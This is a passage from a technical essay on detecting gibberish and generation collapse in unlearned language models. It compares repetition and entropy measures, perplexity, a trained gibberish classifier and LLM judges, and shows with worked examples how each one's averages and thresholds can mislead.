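RWKU calls the same entropy measure "fluency", and *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) also uses the label, listing fluency with reasoning and factuality among the general capabilities that RWKU tests. The name at least correctly implies that higher scores are better, but "variety" would be more accurate because entropy does not depend on whether the words make sense together. Randomly shuffling the words of a good answer would usually leave its entropy the same or raise it.

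The SUITE score is also an average over 500 answers, so it doesn't show what share of them are gibberish. If 10% of a model's answers were single-word loops scoring 0 and the rest scored 752, the average would be 677. A model with no broken answers could get the same average if its answers were all slightly less varied than the original model's. To get a gibberish rate, the evaluator has to score each answer separately and apply a threshold.

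### Five short texts worked by hand

The measures are easy to check on small examples. The five texts here are:

- **Word loop:** "keen" written eight times.
- **Sentence loop:** the NPO sentence "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline." written three times.
- **Fragments:** "The ;. ( ; @ @ ;", which the gradient ascent model of Ling and colleagues wrote when asked which pigment makes plants green.
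- **Fluent answer:** "Chlorophyll gives most plants their green color."
- **List:** "In 1990 she won the Hugo Award. In 1992 she won the Hugo Award. In 1995 she won the Hugo Award."

When split at spaces, the word loop has seven bigrams, all of them "keen keen". This bigram's relative frequency is 1, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$, the entropy is 0.

The sentence loop has 21 words and 20 bigrams. Six of the bigrams lie inside the sentence and occur three times each. The seventh, "discipline. Moreover.", joins one copy to the next and occurs twice. The bigram entropy is therefore

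$$H_2 = 6 \cdot \tfrac{3}{20}\log_2\tfrac{20}{3} + \tfrac{2}{20}\log_2 10 = 2.463 + 0.332 = 2.795 \text{ bits}.$$

The fragments have seven pieces and six different bigrams, so their bigram entropy is $\log_2 6 = 2.585$ bits. The fluent answer also has seven words and six different bigrams, so its bigram entropy is the same. The same steps give the other values, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in the combined score.

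| Measure | Word loop | Sentence loop | Fragments | Fluent answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 8 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Share of distinct bigrams | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Share of the most frequent 4-gram | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Bigram entropy (bits) | 0 | 2.80 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 3.27 |
| Trigram entropy (bits) | 0 | 2.79 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| Combined entropy score | 0 | 279 | 241 | 241 | 335 |
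| Bigram entropy as a share of its maximum | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

All the measures pick out the word loop. The sentence loop is harder to detect because it is three times as long as the fluent answer, which makes it look better on two measures: its combined entropy is higher (279 against 241) and its 4-gram share is lower. Dividing the entropy by its maximum for a text of that length, as in the last row, correctly ranks the fluent answer above the loop.

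Raw entropy works better on long answers. The bigram entropy of the seven-word sentence loop never rises above $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81 bits, however many times the loop repeats, while good text keeps gaining variety as it gets longer. The original Llama model scores 7.52 bits on AlpacaEval, which corresponds to about 184 equally common sequences, so an answer of similar length that repeats the same seven words would stand out clearly.

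The fragments get the same score as the fluent answer on every row, so no threshold on any of these measures can separate them. The measures depend only on which pieces recur, and the pieces here hardly recur.

Some real outputs fall in between. When Ling and colleagues put a biosecurity preface before the chlorophyll question, the RMU-LAT model's answer began "Are / In / In / In / T / T / T / R / T / R / T". This excerpt has 21 pieces, counting the slashes. Its share of distinct bigrams is 0.35, the same as for the sentence loop, but its most frequent 4-gram has a share of only 0.11, lower than in any of the five texts above. The letters change often enough that no sequence of four pieces occurs more than twice.

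### From a score to a flag

Suppose an evaluator flags every answer whose share of distinct bigrams is below a threshold of 0.5. This rule correctly flags both loops and passes the fluent answer and the list, but it wrongly passes the fragments.

The list only just passes, at 0.55. A fourth award, described in its own sentence, would lower the share to 0.48, and the rule would flag a readable answer. Each further award adds seven bigrams, of which only the two containing the year are new, so the share keeps falling towards 2/7, or 0.29. That is below the value for the senseless sentence loop. Lowering the threshold would only delay the problem. The 4-gram share can't separate the two texts even at their present length, since both score 0.17. Song lyrics, recipes and code can also be wrongly flagged for repetition.

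The right threshold depends on the prompts, so it is best to set it using the original model's answers to the same prompts. An evaluator who wants at most one false alarm in 200 can lower the threshold until the rule flags no more than one in 200 of those answers. They should do this before seeing the unlearned model's results, so that they don't choose a threshold that makes a favourite method look good. A threshold set on short factual questions may not suit open-ended requests, which invite more lists.

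In a long answer, a good opening can also hide a bad ending. Suppose an answer has 400 good words, with 90% of their bigrams distinct, and then repeats "keen" 50 times. The share of distinct bigrams over the whole text is still about 0.80, so the answer passes easily. If the evaluator cuts the text into windows of 50 words, the last window scores 0.02.

Flagging an answer when any window fails is close to the SUITE judge's definition, which counts an answer as gibberish if even one passage is broken. Scoring the whole text is closer to the human raters' definition. Using windows of equal length also removes most of the effect of answer length on the measures.

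### Empty, short and repetitive answers

Repetition measures are undefined for a blank answer, and they say little about an answer of one or two words. A composite rule, like the one that Ling and colleagues use for their degenerate rate, covers these cases as well by flagging an answer $y$ when

$$\text{length}(y) < a \quad \text{or} \quad \text{repetition}(y) > b,$$

where an empty answer has length 0 and so always fails. Their description of the measure gives no values for $a$ or $b$, and doesn't say which repetition measure they used. Anyone who wants to reproduce their rates would need those settings.

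The length limit $a$ can flag correct answers that are short. Ling and colleagues applied the rule to 500 questions from each of two sets based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and asked the models to write out the text of the correct option. One sample question asks for the degree of a field extension in algebra, and the correct option is "4". A minimum length of two characters would flag this answer as degenerate. Their rule flagged none of the original model's answers, so it was probably not that strict. Refusals such as "I don't know" can also be short. Tang and Khanna identify refusals separately by searching for stock phrases, and an evaluator could run that check before the length rule.

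How the software cleans the text can also change whether an answer is flagged. With a biosecurity preface, the gradient ascent model answered the chlorophyll question with "The" followed by line breaks, which counts as very short only if the software ignores the line breaks. Without the preface, it answered "The ;. ( ; @ @ ;". This passes a repetition rule, but if the software also removes punctuation, only "The" remains and the length rule flags it. The RMU answer "This is a saaaa" could pass with or without this cleaning, because it has four different words and only the last is broken.

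### Agents that do not finish their task

A rule can also check the format of an answer instead of its wording. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. The agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result. It repeats this until it writes a final answer after a fixed marker, with a limit of six rounds.

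Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents still revealed personal details that they should have forgotten. An agent that can no longer follow the format reveals nothing, and would look like a success if they counted only leaks. They therefore report a degeneration rate, the percentage of runs that end without a proper final answer. A run counts as degenerate if any of these four things happens:

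- The final-answer marker is missing.
- The place for the answer contains more of the tool-calling format.
- The answer is empty.
- The run ends through a fallback in the tool system.

They record a total collapse if the rate reaches 50% on either the forget or the retain questions. Checking only the forget questions can miss a collapse. After one version of UNDIAL, a method that trains the model on altered versions of its own predictions, a Llama agent failed on 43.5% of the forget questions but 58.0% of the retain questions.

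Yu and colleagues state that, besides gibberish, the degeneration rate includes agents that refuse everything and agents that give a coherent answer in the wrong format. In a control experiment without unlearning, they fine-tuned a small add-on to a Llama model on question-answer pairs about people who were not in the forget set. With the add-on loaded, the agent broke off with a format error on 92.8% of queries. It typically skipped the thoughts and tool calls and started with "A:", in the style of its fine-tuning data. An agent can therefore have a degeneration rate above 90% merely because it has learned a different format.

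The check can also miss gibberish. None of the four conditions concerns the wording of the answer, so word salad after a correct final-answer marker would pass. To measure how much of an agent's degeneration is gibberish, an evaluator would have to run a text detector on the full transcripts, including those from runs that passed.

### Perplexity under a second model

Fragments and word salad get past repetition rules, but they are unlikely sequences of words, which suggests using likelihood as a detector. A second language model, one that has not been through unlearning, reads the answer and gives each token a probability $q$ based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of an answer with $T$ tokens is

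$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that a second model gives to the tokens in an answer. If the model gives every token a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10, and if it predicts every token with certainty, the perplexity is 1. The rule flags answers with a perplexity above some threshold, on the assumption that nonsense is hard to predict.

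A healthy language model gives high probability to loops. After a few repetitions of "keen", it will predict another "keen" with great confidence, because continuing a pattern is usually right. Mekala and colleagues tried measuring perplexity under another model, following Gandikota and colleagues, who had used this method in 2024 under the name "reverse perplexity". The method gave high probabilities to repetitive nonsense, which greedy decoding tends to produce, so Mekala and colleagues chose a trained classifier instead.

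Some invented but plausible numbers show how this failure happens. Suppose the second model gives the first "keen" a probability of 0.00001, the second 0.01, the third 0.3 and every later one 0.95. Eight repetitions then have a perplexity of 9.0, because the improbable start still weighs heavily in the average. Fifty repetitions have a perplexity of 1.5, which would be lower than that of almost any normal sentence. Perplexity keeps falling as the loop gets longer, which makes the output look healthier.

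In Lu and colleagues' example, the "keen" answer has a perplexity of 4.5 and the retrained model's fluent wrong answer has 2.7, a small gap for two texts that differ so much. A general-purpose model, which has not learned the style of TOFU answers, might not even give the "keen" answer the higher perplexity.

A second threshold for low perplexity would catch the loops, but it would also flag stock refusals and famous quotations, which are just as predictable. It is safer to use a repetition rule for loops and perplexity only for fragments and word salad. Rare names and technical terms can still raise the perplexity of a good answer, especially when the answer is only a few words long and one unusual name can dominate the average.

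Some papers report the perplexity of a fixed text that the model did not write, so it does not directly measure gibberish in the model's output. Ling and colleagues calculated how unlikely the correct answers had become under each unlearned model. On general-knowledge questions with an added reference to hazardous material, this perplexity was 1.58 for the original model and about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ after gradient ascent. Such a high value is a strong sign that something is wrong with the model, but perplexity of this kind can also be very high for a model whose answers mostly pass the composite rule. On questions that followed a hazardous example, RMU-LAT had a perplexity of about 237,000, compared with 4.16 for the original model.

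### Improbable rare tokens

Averaging over the whole answer can also hide a few broken tokens in an otherwise normal text. A token-level rule avoids this by looking for individual tokens that are both rare in ordinary text and improbable where they appear. It might flag an answer if, for any token,

$$\text{frequency}(y_t) < r \quad \text{and} \quad \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) < \tau,$$

where $r$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. Using both conditions protects a rare surname that fits its context, as well as a common word in a slightly surprising place.

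This kind of rule comes from outside unlearning. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, appear to use one for a reasoning model. A check that takes little compute is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own responses. Each batch for ZAYA1-8B had 128 prompts with 16 responses each, or 2,048 responses, and most could run to 81,920 tokens. A language model judge would need a lot of compute to read them all, whereas the model already calculates the token probabilities as it writes.

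The rule could catch stray fragments such as "inA" in the middle of a sentence, but it would miss a loop of common words for the same reason that perplexity does. It also needs some adjustment for unlearned models. Under greedy decoding, very low probabilities are uncommon unless the model spreads its probability over many tokens at every step. A collapsed model may also assign high probability to its own nonsense, in which case the rule would miss it. Taking the probabilities from the original model instead should help with both problems, but it requires running a second model over every answer.

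## Flagging gibberish with a trained text classifier

A trained classifier learns to recognize gibberish from labelled examples, so it can catch several symptoms without a separate rule for each. Mekala and colleagues chose a small public model, madhurjindal/autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457, after perplexity failed on repetitive text, and other unlearning papers have since used it. Most papers report its average probability, which is easily misread as the share of answers that are gibberish.

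### Four classes and an accuracy of 97.36%

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a compact language model that reads text but does not write it. With 67 million parameters, it is about 45 times smaller than the 3-billion-parameter models it often checks. For each text it calculates four probabilities that add up to 1, one for each class. The developer, madhurjindal, in *Gibberish Detector*, defines the classes with an example of each:

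| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The words mean nothing even on their own | "dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd" |
| Word salad | Real words that mean nothing together | "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai" |
| Mild gibberish | Errors of grammar or word sense that spoil the meaning | "Madhur study in a teacher" |
| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | "I love this website" |

An evaluator has to decide which classes count as gibberish. The developer's sample code for a chatbot rejects only noise and word salad, while the sample code for moderating posts rejects everything that isn't clean. The chatbot grouping is close to the SUITE raters' definition, since people can usually follow mild gibberish, and the moderation grouping is closer to the SUITE judge's.

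The developer describes the training data only as "carefully curated". The model's file listing, *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457*, names a dataset but gives no information about its size, sources or labelling.

The classifier chose the right class for 97.36% of the validation texts. The developer doesn't say how many texts there were, but the published figures allow a good guess. The accuracy, printed to 16 decimal places, equals 1,473/1,513. The unweighted averages over classes also equal the averages weighted by class size, which normally means the classes are equally large. The smallest validation set that fits both facts has 6,052 texts, 1,513 from each of the four classes, with 160 mistakes.

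Some of those mistakes may be harmless, since confusing noise with word salad makes no difference to an evaluator who flags both. Marking clean text as gibberish matters more, but the developer doesn't break the mistakes down by class. If the classifier flagged 2.6% of clean texts, a model that never produced gibberish would still have a measured gibberish rate of 2.6%.

A bigger concern is that the classifier's accuracy may not carry over to unlearned models. The developer built it to check what people type into chatbots and websites, where the typical problems are random keystrokes, spam and bad grammar. None of the class descriptions or examples includes a word repeated over and over, which is one of the most common symptoms of generation collapse.

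### Text Cleanness and later versions

Mekala and colleagues ran the classifier on greedy answers to the TOFU forget questions. They took the "non-gibberish probability" of each answer and called the average Text Cleanness. For $N$ answers,

$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{clean} \mid y_i).$$

This formula assumes that only the clean class counts as non-gibberish. That is the natural reading, but they don't state how they treated mild gibberish. They offered the average as a less resource-intensive alternative to a language model judge, and also compared the individual probabilities with those of a retrained model.

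The classifier suits answers like one an NPO model gave when asked for the profession of an invented author's father. The answer begins "bHs she San's his el friend". A repetition rule would probably fail to flag this opening, because no word in it occurs twice.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) included the same classifier in *OpenUnlearning*, a code base with nine unlearning methods and 16 evaluation measures that other researchers now build on. They call the classifier's score Forget Fluency, which is easy to confuse with RWKU's entropy-based "fluency".

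When they compared eight unlearning methods, Dorna and colleagues did not report Forget Fluency separately. They combined it with Model Utility, a TOFU score for how well the model answers questions outside the forget set. They first scaled both relative to the original model, then took their harmonic mean:

$$U = \frac{2FM}{F+M},$$

where $F$ is the scaled fluency and $M$ the scaled Model Utility. Gradient difference scored 0.79. That could mean that Model Utility was intact and fluency had dropped to 0.65, or the reverse, or something in between. Nobody can work out from the combined score how much gibberish the model produced.

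Dorna and colleagues also tested how reliably 12 unlearning measures detect remaining knowledge. They did not include Forget Fluency, since it does not measure knowledge. Its inclusion in a standard code base makes it easier to use, but is not evidence that it works on unlearned models.

Two other papers report the average more directly. Tang and Khanna list the mean clean probability for 400 forget questions beside their repetition measures. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* studies models that answer questions about images, and its GIB score probably comes from this classifier too.

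In one of that paper's experiments, the GIB score on the forget set was 83.7% after gradient ascent. This doesn't mean that 16.3% of the answers were gibberish. The paper also gives no GIB score for the model before unlearning, so the score may already have been below 100%.

### Equal averages with different gibberish rates

Consider two invented sets of ten answers. Set A has seven good answers, one that is mildly broken and two that are word salad. Set B has ten answers that are all slightly awkward. The classifier might give them these probabilities:

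| Set | Number of answers | Clean | Mild gibberish | Word salad | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| A | 1 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A | 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| B | 5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 5 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The clean probabilities add up to 7 in both sets, so both have a Text Cleanness of 0.70. To get a gibberish rate, the evaluator has to turn each answer's probabilities into a yes or no, and the result depends on the rule:

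| Rule for flagging an answer | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean below 0.5 | 30% | 0% |
| Clean below 0.7 | 30% | 50% |
| Clean below 0.8 | 30% | 100% |
| Clean plus mild gibberish below 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

Changing the threshold makes no difference to set A, because its answers are either clearly good or clearly bad. In set B, it changes the share of answers flagged from 0% to 100%. Accepting mild gibberish, as in the last row, returns set B to 0% and reduces the number of flagged answers in set A by one.

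Another common rule flags an answer unless "clean" is its most probable class. In these two sets, this rule gives the same result as a threshold of 0.5, but it can be more lenient because, with four classes, "clean" can come first with a probability of just over 25%.

An average does put some limits on the rate. If the average clean probability is $m$ and the evaluator flags answers below a threshold $t$, the flagged share $f$ must satisfy

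$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{m}{t}\right) \;\le\; f \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-m}{1-t}\right).$$

The lower limit applies when the flagged answers score 0 and the others score exactly $t$, and the upper limit when the flagged answers score just below $t$ and the others score 1. With a threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.95 allows a rate between 0% and 10%, and an average of 0.70 allows 0% to 60%. The average at Tang and Khanna's strongest setting was 0.481, which allows about 4% to 100%.

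The quantity $1-m$ would be a good estimate of the share of answers that aren't clean only if the classifier were calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability of being clean really are clean. Nobody seems to have checked this on the output of unlearned models. Until someone does, it is safer to report a flagged share with its threshold and grouping of classes, and to publish all four probabilities for every answer so that others can apply a different rule.

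### Documented failures

Mekala and colleagues point out that Text Cleanness does not penalize fluent answers that contradict the question, which is the best-documented limitation of this approach. On TOFU's 1% task, NPO scored 0.95 and the retrained model 0.94. But a language model judge that also looked for contradictions accepted only 65% of NPO's answers, compared with 97% of the retrained model's. As an example of a contradiction, the judge's instructions give a question about a man called Mohit Khasran and an answer about "Mohit Khasranav".

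The classifier correctly passes a readable contradiction, so a high Text Cleanness score does not prove that the answers are sensible.

The classifier also scores good text below the maximum. On the 10% task, the judge accepted every answer from the original model, but the model's Text Cleanness was 0.93. Retrained models scored between 0.94 and 0.96. An unlearned model that scores 0.94 may therefore produce no more gibberish than the original or retrained models.

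Sometimes the gap is larger. With Llama-3.2-3B, the judge accepted 63% of the answers after IdkPO, the DPO form of refusal training, but Text Cleanness was only 0.46. Even if all the rejected answers scored 0, the accepted ones averaged no more than 0.73. The classifier may be giving low scores to readable refusals, or the judge may be accepting too many answers. The judge's figure also varied a lot between the three training runs, so this one result can't show which explanation is right.

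Tang and Khanna's figures point to a failure on repetitive text, although they don't describe it as one. The table gives three of their measurements at each weight of the CLReg term:

| Weight of the CLReg term | Mean clean probability | Ratio of distinct tokens | Share of the most frequent 4-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.868 | 0.927 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.887 | 0.860 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.613 | 0.228 |
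| 1 | 0.585 | 0.380 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.481 | 0.280 | 0.618 |

The classifier responds to heavy repetition, since its mean clean probability falls by almost half from top to bottom. But at a weight of 2, the mean still seems too high for answers this repetitive. If it came entirely from answers as varied as those at a weight of 0, at least 48.1% of the answers would have to be that varied, and they alone would bring the average ratio of distinct tokens to 0.446. The measured ratio was 0.280, so some of the more repetitive answers must have received a fair probability of being clean.

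The scores also conflict in the first two rows, where the change is smaller. At a weight of 0.3, the answers were slightly more repetitive than at 0 by both repetition measures, but the classifier rated them slightly cleaner. Tang and Khanna conclude from the classifier's score that the output had become more coherent, but the difference is only 0.019, and the repetition measures are a reason to doubt it.

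### Expected failures

Other failures seem likely given how the classifier works and what its developer built it for, but the unlearning papers don't test for them.

Very short answers are one example. The developer defines clean text as a complete and meaningful sentence, but many correct answers in SUITE are a single word. The classifier could reasonably put such an answer in any of the four classes.

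Unusual names could also cause false alarms. DistilBERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so a rare surname may look much like random letters. Lists of names are especially risky because they resemble the developer's example of word salad. Tang and Khanna quote a question about three German nuclear plants from MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning books and news. The correct answer, "Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2", has no verb and would be hard to recognize as meaningful without the question, which the classifier doesn't see. Retrained models score high on TOFU, which suggests that names inside full sentences cause few false alarms.

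The classifier is for English only, so it may label a fluent German answer as noise. An evaluator who wants to flag unexpected switches of language should use a language detector, which would keep readable German separate from nonsense. The classifier may also flag correct code, formulas and tables, because they are unlike the sentences in the clean class.

The classifier could miss long loops of valid sentences, like the NPO answer about discipline. It could also miss loops that start late in an answer, because DistilBERT can read at most 512 tokens at a time and the developer's sample code cuts off the rest. If a 1,000-token answer starts to loop after 600 tokens, the classifier never receives the loop. Splitting the answer into windows and classifying each one would fix the cut-off, but a window of repeated valid sentences might still pass, so a repetition rule is better for detecting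 that kind of loop.

Before measuring anything, an evaluator can check for all of these problems by running the classifier on a few dozen human-labelled texts of each kind, such as one-word answers, lists of names, code and sentence loops. The evaluator can then send the kinds of answers that the classifier gets wrong to another detector.

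## Flagging gibberish with a language model judge and checking it against people

Unlike the classifier, a language model judge can read the question along with the answer, so it can recognize a bare list of names as a sensible reply. It works from written instructions instead of labelled examples, so it is easy to adapt to a new definition of gibberish. But its verdicts depend on the wording of those instructions and on the underlying model, so evaluators need to compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

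### The SUITE judge

For SUITE, Peleg and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, as the judge. Its instructions contain the stricter of the two SUITE definitions, which counts a response as gibberish if even one passage is broken. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs only YES (gibberish) or NO. The gibberish rate is the percentage of YES verdicts. With all the question variants, a single model gives more than 2,000 answers per topic, and few research groups could pay people to read them all.

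The prompt provides the reference answer as context and instructs the judge not to use it to evaluate correctness. The prompt doesn't explain why the judge needs this context, but one possible reason is that some correct answers could look like stray fragments. For example, "STS-51-L" is the code of the Challenger's last mission, and "L" is the first letter to appear twice in "Challenger". The reference answer shows that a short code or a single letter is the right kind of reply.

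The reference answer must not affect the verdict in any other way, because unlearning is supposed to make the model answer forget questions incorrectly. If the judge marked wrong answers as gibberish, the measured gibberish rate would rise whenever a method successfully removed knowledge. The judge could also excuse nonsense because it contains the right answer.

Both risks appear in answers to a question about the symbolic yearly salary Steve Jobs accepted when he returned as Apple's permanent CEO. The reference answer is one dollar. An NPO model answered "500,000 dollars", which is wrong but readable, so the verdict should be NO. A gradient difference model's answer should get a YES even though it began with the correct amount, because it then listed smaller and smaller amounts, from one cent down to a tiny fraction of a cent.

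A judge told to ignore correctness may still consider it. An evaluator can test this by running the judge twice more, once without the reference answer and once with the reference answer from a different question. If many verdicts on ordinary wrong answers change, the judge is partly measuring correctness.

### 14 people and 278 questions

Peleg and colleagues had 14 people check the judge. The participants saw forget questions with answers from five versions of Llama-3.2-3B, each unlearned with a different method, and marked every answer as gibberish or not. All 14 rated the same 10 questions, and three people rated each of the others. The judge's labels differed from the participants' on 4 of the 278 questions, or 1.4%.

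The participants were unanimous on 9 of the 10 shared questions (90%) and 257 of the other 268 (95.9%). They therefore disagreed with each other on 12 questions, while the judge disagreed with them on 4. Fourteen people are less likely to be unanimous than three, so the lower figure for the shared questions doesn't mean that they were harder. If each person had an independent 1.4% chance of giving the unusual verdict, three people would all agree on 95.9% of questions, but 14 would all agree on only 82%.

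High agreement can also be an accident of the sample. If only 1% of the answers were gibberish, a useless judge that always replied NO would agree with people 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the SUITE sample had equal numbers of answers from the five methods, their published gibberish rates imply that the judge flagged about 148 of the 278. Chance agreement would then be about 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.97. So the judge's agreement with people is close to perfect on this sample, and the mix of answers doesn't explain it.

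The four errors could be false alarms, missed gibberish or a mix, and the two kinds affect a gibberish rate differently. Under the same assumption about the sample, if all four were false alarms, the judge would flag about 3% of the answers that people find readable. If all four were misses, it would pass about 2.6% of the gibberish. Neither would matter much for a method with a gibberish rate near 80%, but for a method with a true rate of 1%, a 3% false alarm rate would raise the measured rate to about 4%.

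False alarms seem more likely than misses, because the judge's definition of gibberish is stricter than the one the participants used. They would come more from that difference than from mistakes by the judge. They are probably rare on ordinary text, since the judge flagged only 0.4% of the original Llama model's answers.

The check covers one model and answers of at most 50 tokens. Peleg and colleagues used the same judge on Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, which may produce other kinds of gibberish. The judge probably works on them too, since repeated words look much the same whichever model wrote them. I am less confident about answers of 1,000 tokens, where the judge has to detect a short broken passage in a long text.

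### Why overall quality is harder to judge

The same 14 people also did a second task, on which the judge was much less reliable. For SUITE's Relative Generation Quality (RGQ) measure, the judge compares an unlearned model's answers to 100 everyday requests with the original model's answers. The score is the share of comparisons that the unlearned model wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so 50% means the two models are equally good.

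Peleg and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the two answers in opposite orders. The judge favored the second answer, which won 21.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the first. Excluding pairs it called a tie both times, the judge gave conflicting verdicts in 55.3% of cases when the order was swapped. Peleg and colleagues therefore counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

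People found this task hard as well. They weren't unanimous on any of the three shared pairs, and they were unanimous on 54.1% of the others. Part of the drop from 95.9% on the yes-or-no question comes from the number of options, since participants could choose either answer or "about the same". But three people guessing at random would all agree 25% of the time with two options and 11% with three, which is too small a difference to explain the whole drop.

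The bigger reason is probably that "better" combines several qualities. Participants had to weigh helpfulness, fluency and correctness, and two careful readers can weigh these differently, or one may notice a factual error that the other misses. The answers were also often about equally good, and the judge called a tie about 62% of the time. A gibberish verdict depends on one property of a single text, so the order of answers cannot affect it. A reader can see that "Paul B B B B B" is broken without knowing when the Challenger first flew. Few of the SUITE answers were borderline, which also helped.

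A gibberish judge could roughly agree with people on average and still misjudge individual methods, as the RGQ judge did. On average, that judge gave the unlearned models 47.27% and people gave them 44.09%. But people found the judge too harsh on JensUn++, the refusal-based method that Peleg and colleagues propose, and too lenient on PDU, which treats unlearning as an optimization problem with constraints. Such errors partly cancel in the average but can change which method ranks highest.

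### Forget Utility

Other judges assess slightly different properties, and some of their scores can't be converted into a gibberish rate. Forget Utility, which Mekala and colleagues introduced for TOFU, is the share of answers to forget questions that GPT-4o mini accepts as sensible and consistent with the question. GPT-4o mini rejects nonsense, but it also rejects fluent answers that change the name of the person in the question.

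This is a reasonable measure of whether an answer is useful to the person who asked, but it gives only an upper limit on the rate of gibberish. If a model has a Forget Utility of 0.83, the judge rejected 17% of its answers, and some or all of those may be readable contradictions.

For example, AltPO, the method Mekala and colleagues propose, had a Forget Utility between 0.83 and 0.86 on the three TOFU tasks. They state that it never produced nonsense and that it lost points for small changes to names. If so, its gibberish rate was 0%, but subtracting its Forget Utility from 1 would give at least 14%.

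The judge also rejects some answers from models that have not been through unlearning. On the 1% task, which has 40 questions, it accepted 90% of the original fine-tuned model's answers and rejected about four. These rejections could be real contradictions or mistakes by the judge, and a person would have to read the answers to tell which.

To separate unreadable answers from irrelevant ones, an evaluator can ask the judge two yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it is readable as language, and whether it fits the question. The gibberish rate is the share of answers that fail the readability question. The share that pass both is close to Forget Utility.

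### Generation Quality on a scale from 0 to 2

*ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded scale. The benchmark tests models that read both images and text, using medical reports and labour contracts for 1,000 invented people. The model must forget seven people in each of 100 successive rounds. Collapse is a particular concern because each round changes a model that earlier rounds may already have damaged.

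The Generation Quality score comes from another judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, which rates only fluency and readability, not whether the answer is correct, complete, helpful or safe. A score of 0 means disfluent or unreadable, 1 means understandable but unnatural, and 2 means fluent and natural. Wang and colleagues designed the score mainly to diagnose generation collapse, since a model that writes repeated characters or garbled text will score close to 0. Over the 100 rounds, some methods reached low accuracy on the forgotten people by severely damaging the whole model, and that accuracy alone would not reveal the damage.

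The share of answers that score 0 is a gibberish rate, and a close match for the definition that the SUITE participants used. An answer with one or two garbled words would probably score 1. The average score is less informative. If the average is $m$, the share of zeros $p_0$ can be anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\,1-m) \;\le\; p_0 \;\le\; 1-\frac{m}{2}.$$

An average of 0.1 means that between 90% and 95% of the answers are unreadable, so the average works well for detecting a complete collapse. An average of 1.6 could mean that anywhere from 0% to 20% are unreadable. The rate is 20% if every answer is either unreadable or perfect, and 0% if the imperfect answers are all merely awkward.

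The score is also imprecise in a single round because it is based on few answers. Each invented person has 16 questions, of which 15 are multiple choice and one asks for a description. Generation Quality applies to the descriptions, so a round with seven people has only seven answers to score, and one unreadable answer changes the gibberish rate by 14 percentage points. Pooling the descriptions from all earlier rounds, or using those of the 180 people in each retain set, would give a steadier figure.

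The table compares the four judges.

| Measure | What the judge decides | Effect of a fluent contradiction | Can it give a gibberish rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUITE gibberish judge | Whether the answer contains any gibberish | None | Yes, the share of YES verdicts |
| Forget Utility | Whether the answer is sensible and fits the question | The answer fails | Only an upper limit |
| Generation Quality | How readable the answer is, from 0 to 2 | None | Yes, the share of zeros |
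| RGQ | Which of two answers is better | May lose the comparison | No |

### Validating a judge on a new dataset

A judge that works on SUITE may fail on longer answers, other languages or an unlearning method that breaks models in a new way. Checking it again takes a few hundred human verdicts. The people and the judge should use the same written definition of gibberish, including rules for empty, partly broken and cut-off answers. Otherwise, the evaluator cannot tell the judge's mistakes from disagreements caused by different definitions.

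The next step is to run the judge on every answer and draw a sample for people to read. A simple random sample is inefficient when gibberish is rare. If 1% of a method's answers are gibberish, 100 random answers will contain about one, which is too few to estimate how much gibberish the judge misses. It is better to group the answers by method and by the judge's verdict, then sample from each group. Grouping by method matters because of the kind of bias that appeared in the RGQ results.

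At least three people should rate each answer, without knowing which method produced it or what the judge decided. An odd number of raters always gives a majority on a yes-or-no question. A small set of answers that everyone rates, like the 10 shared questions in SUITE, helps reveal raters who have misunderstood the instructions. The evaluator should also report how often the judge disagreed with a unanimous human verdict, because the judge is more likely to be wrong in those cases than when the raters were split.

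The following example uses invented numbers for two methods with 1,000 answers each. People check 50 answers from each group:

| Method | Judge's verdict | Answers in the group | Answers checked | People: gibberish | People: readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gibberish | 800 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| A | Readable | 200 | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| B | Gibberish | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | Readable | 950 | 50 | 1 | 49 |

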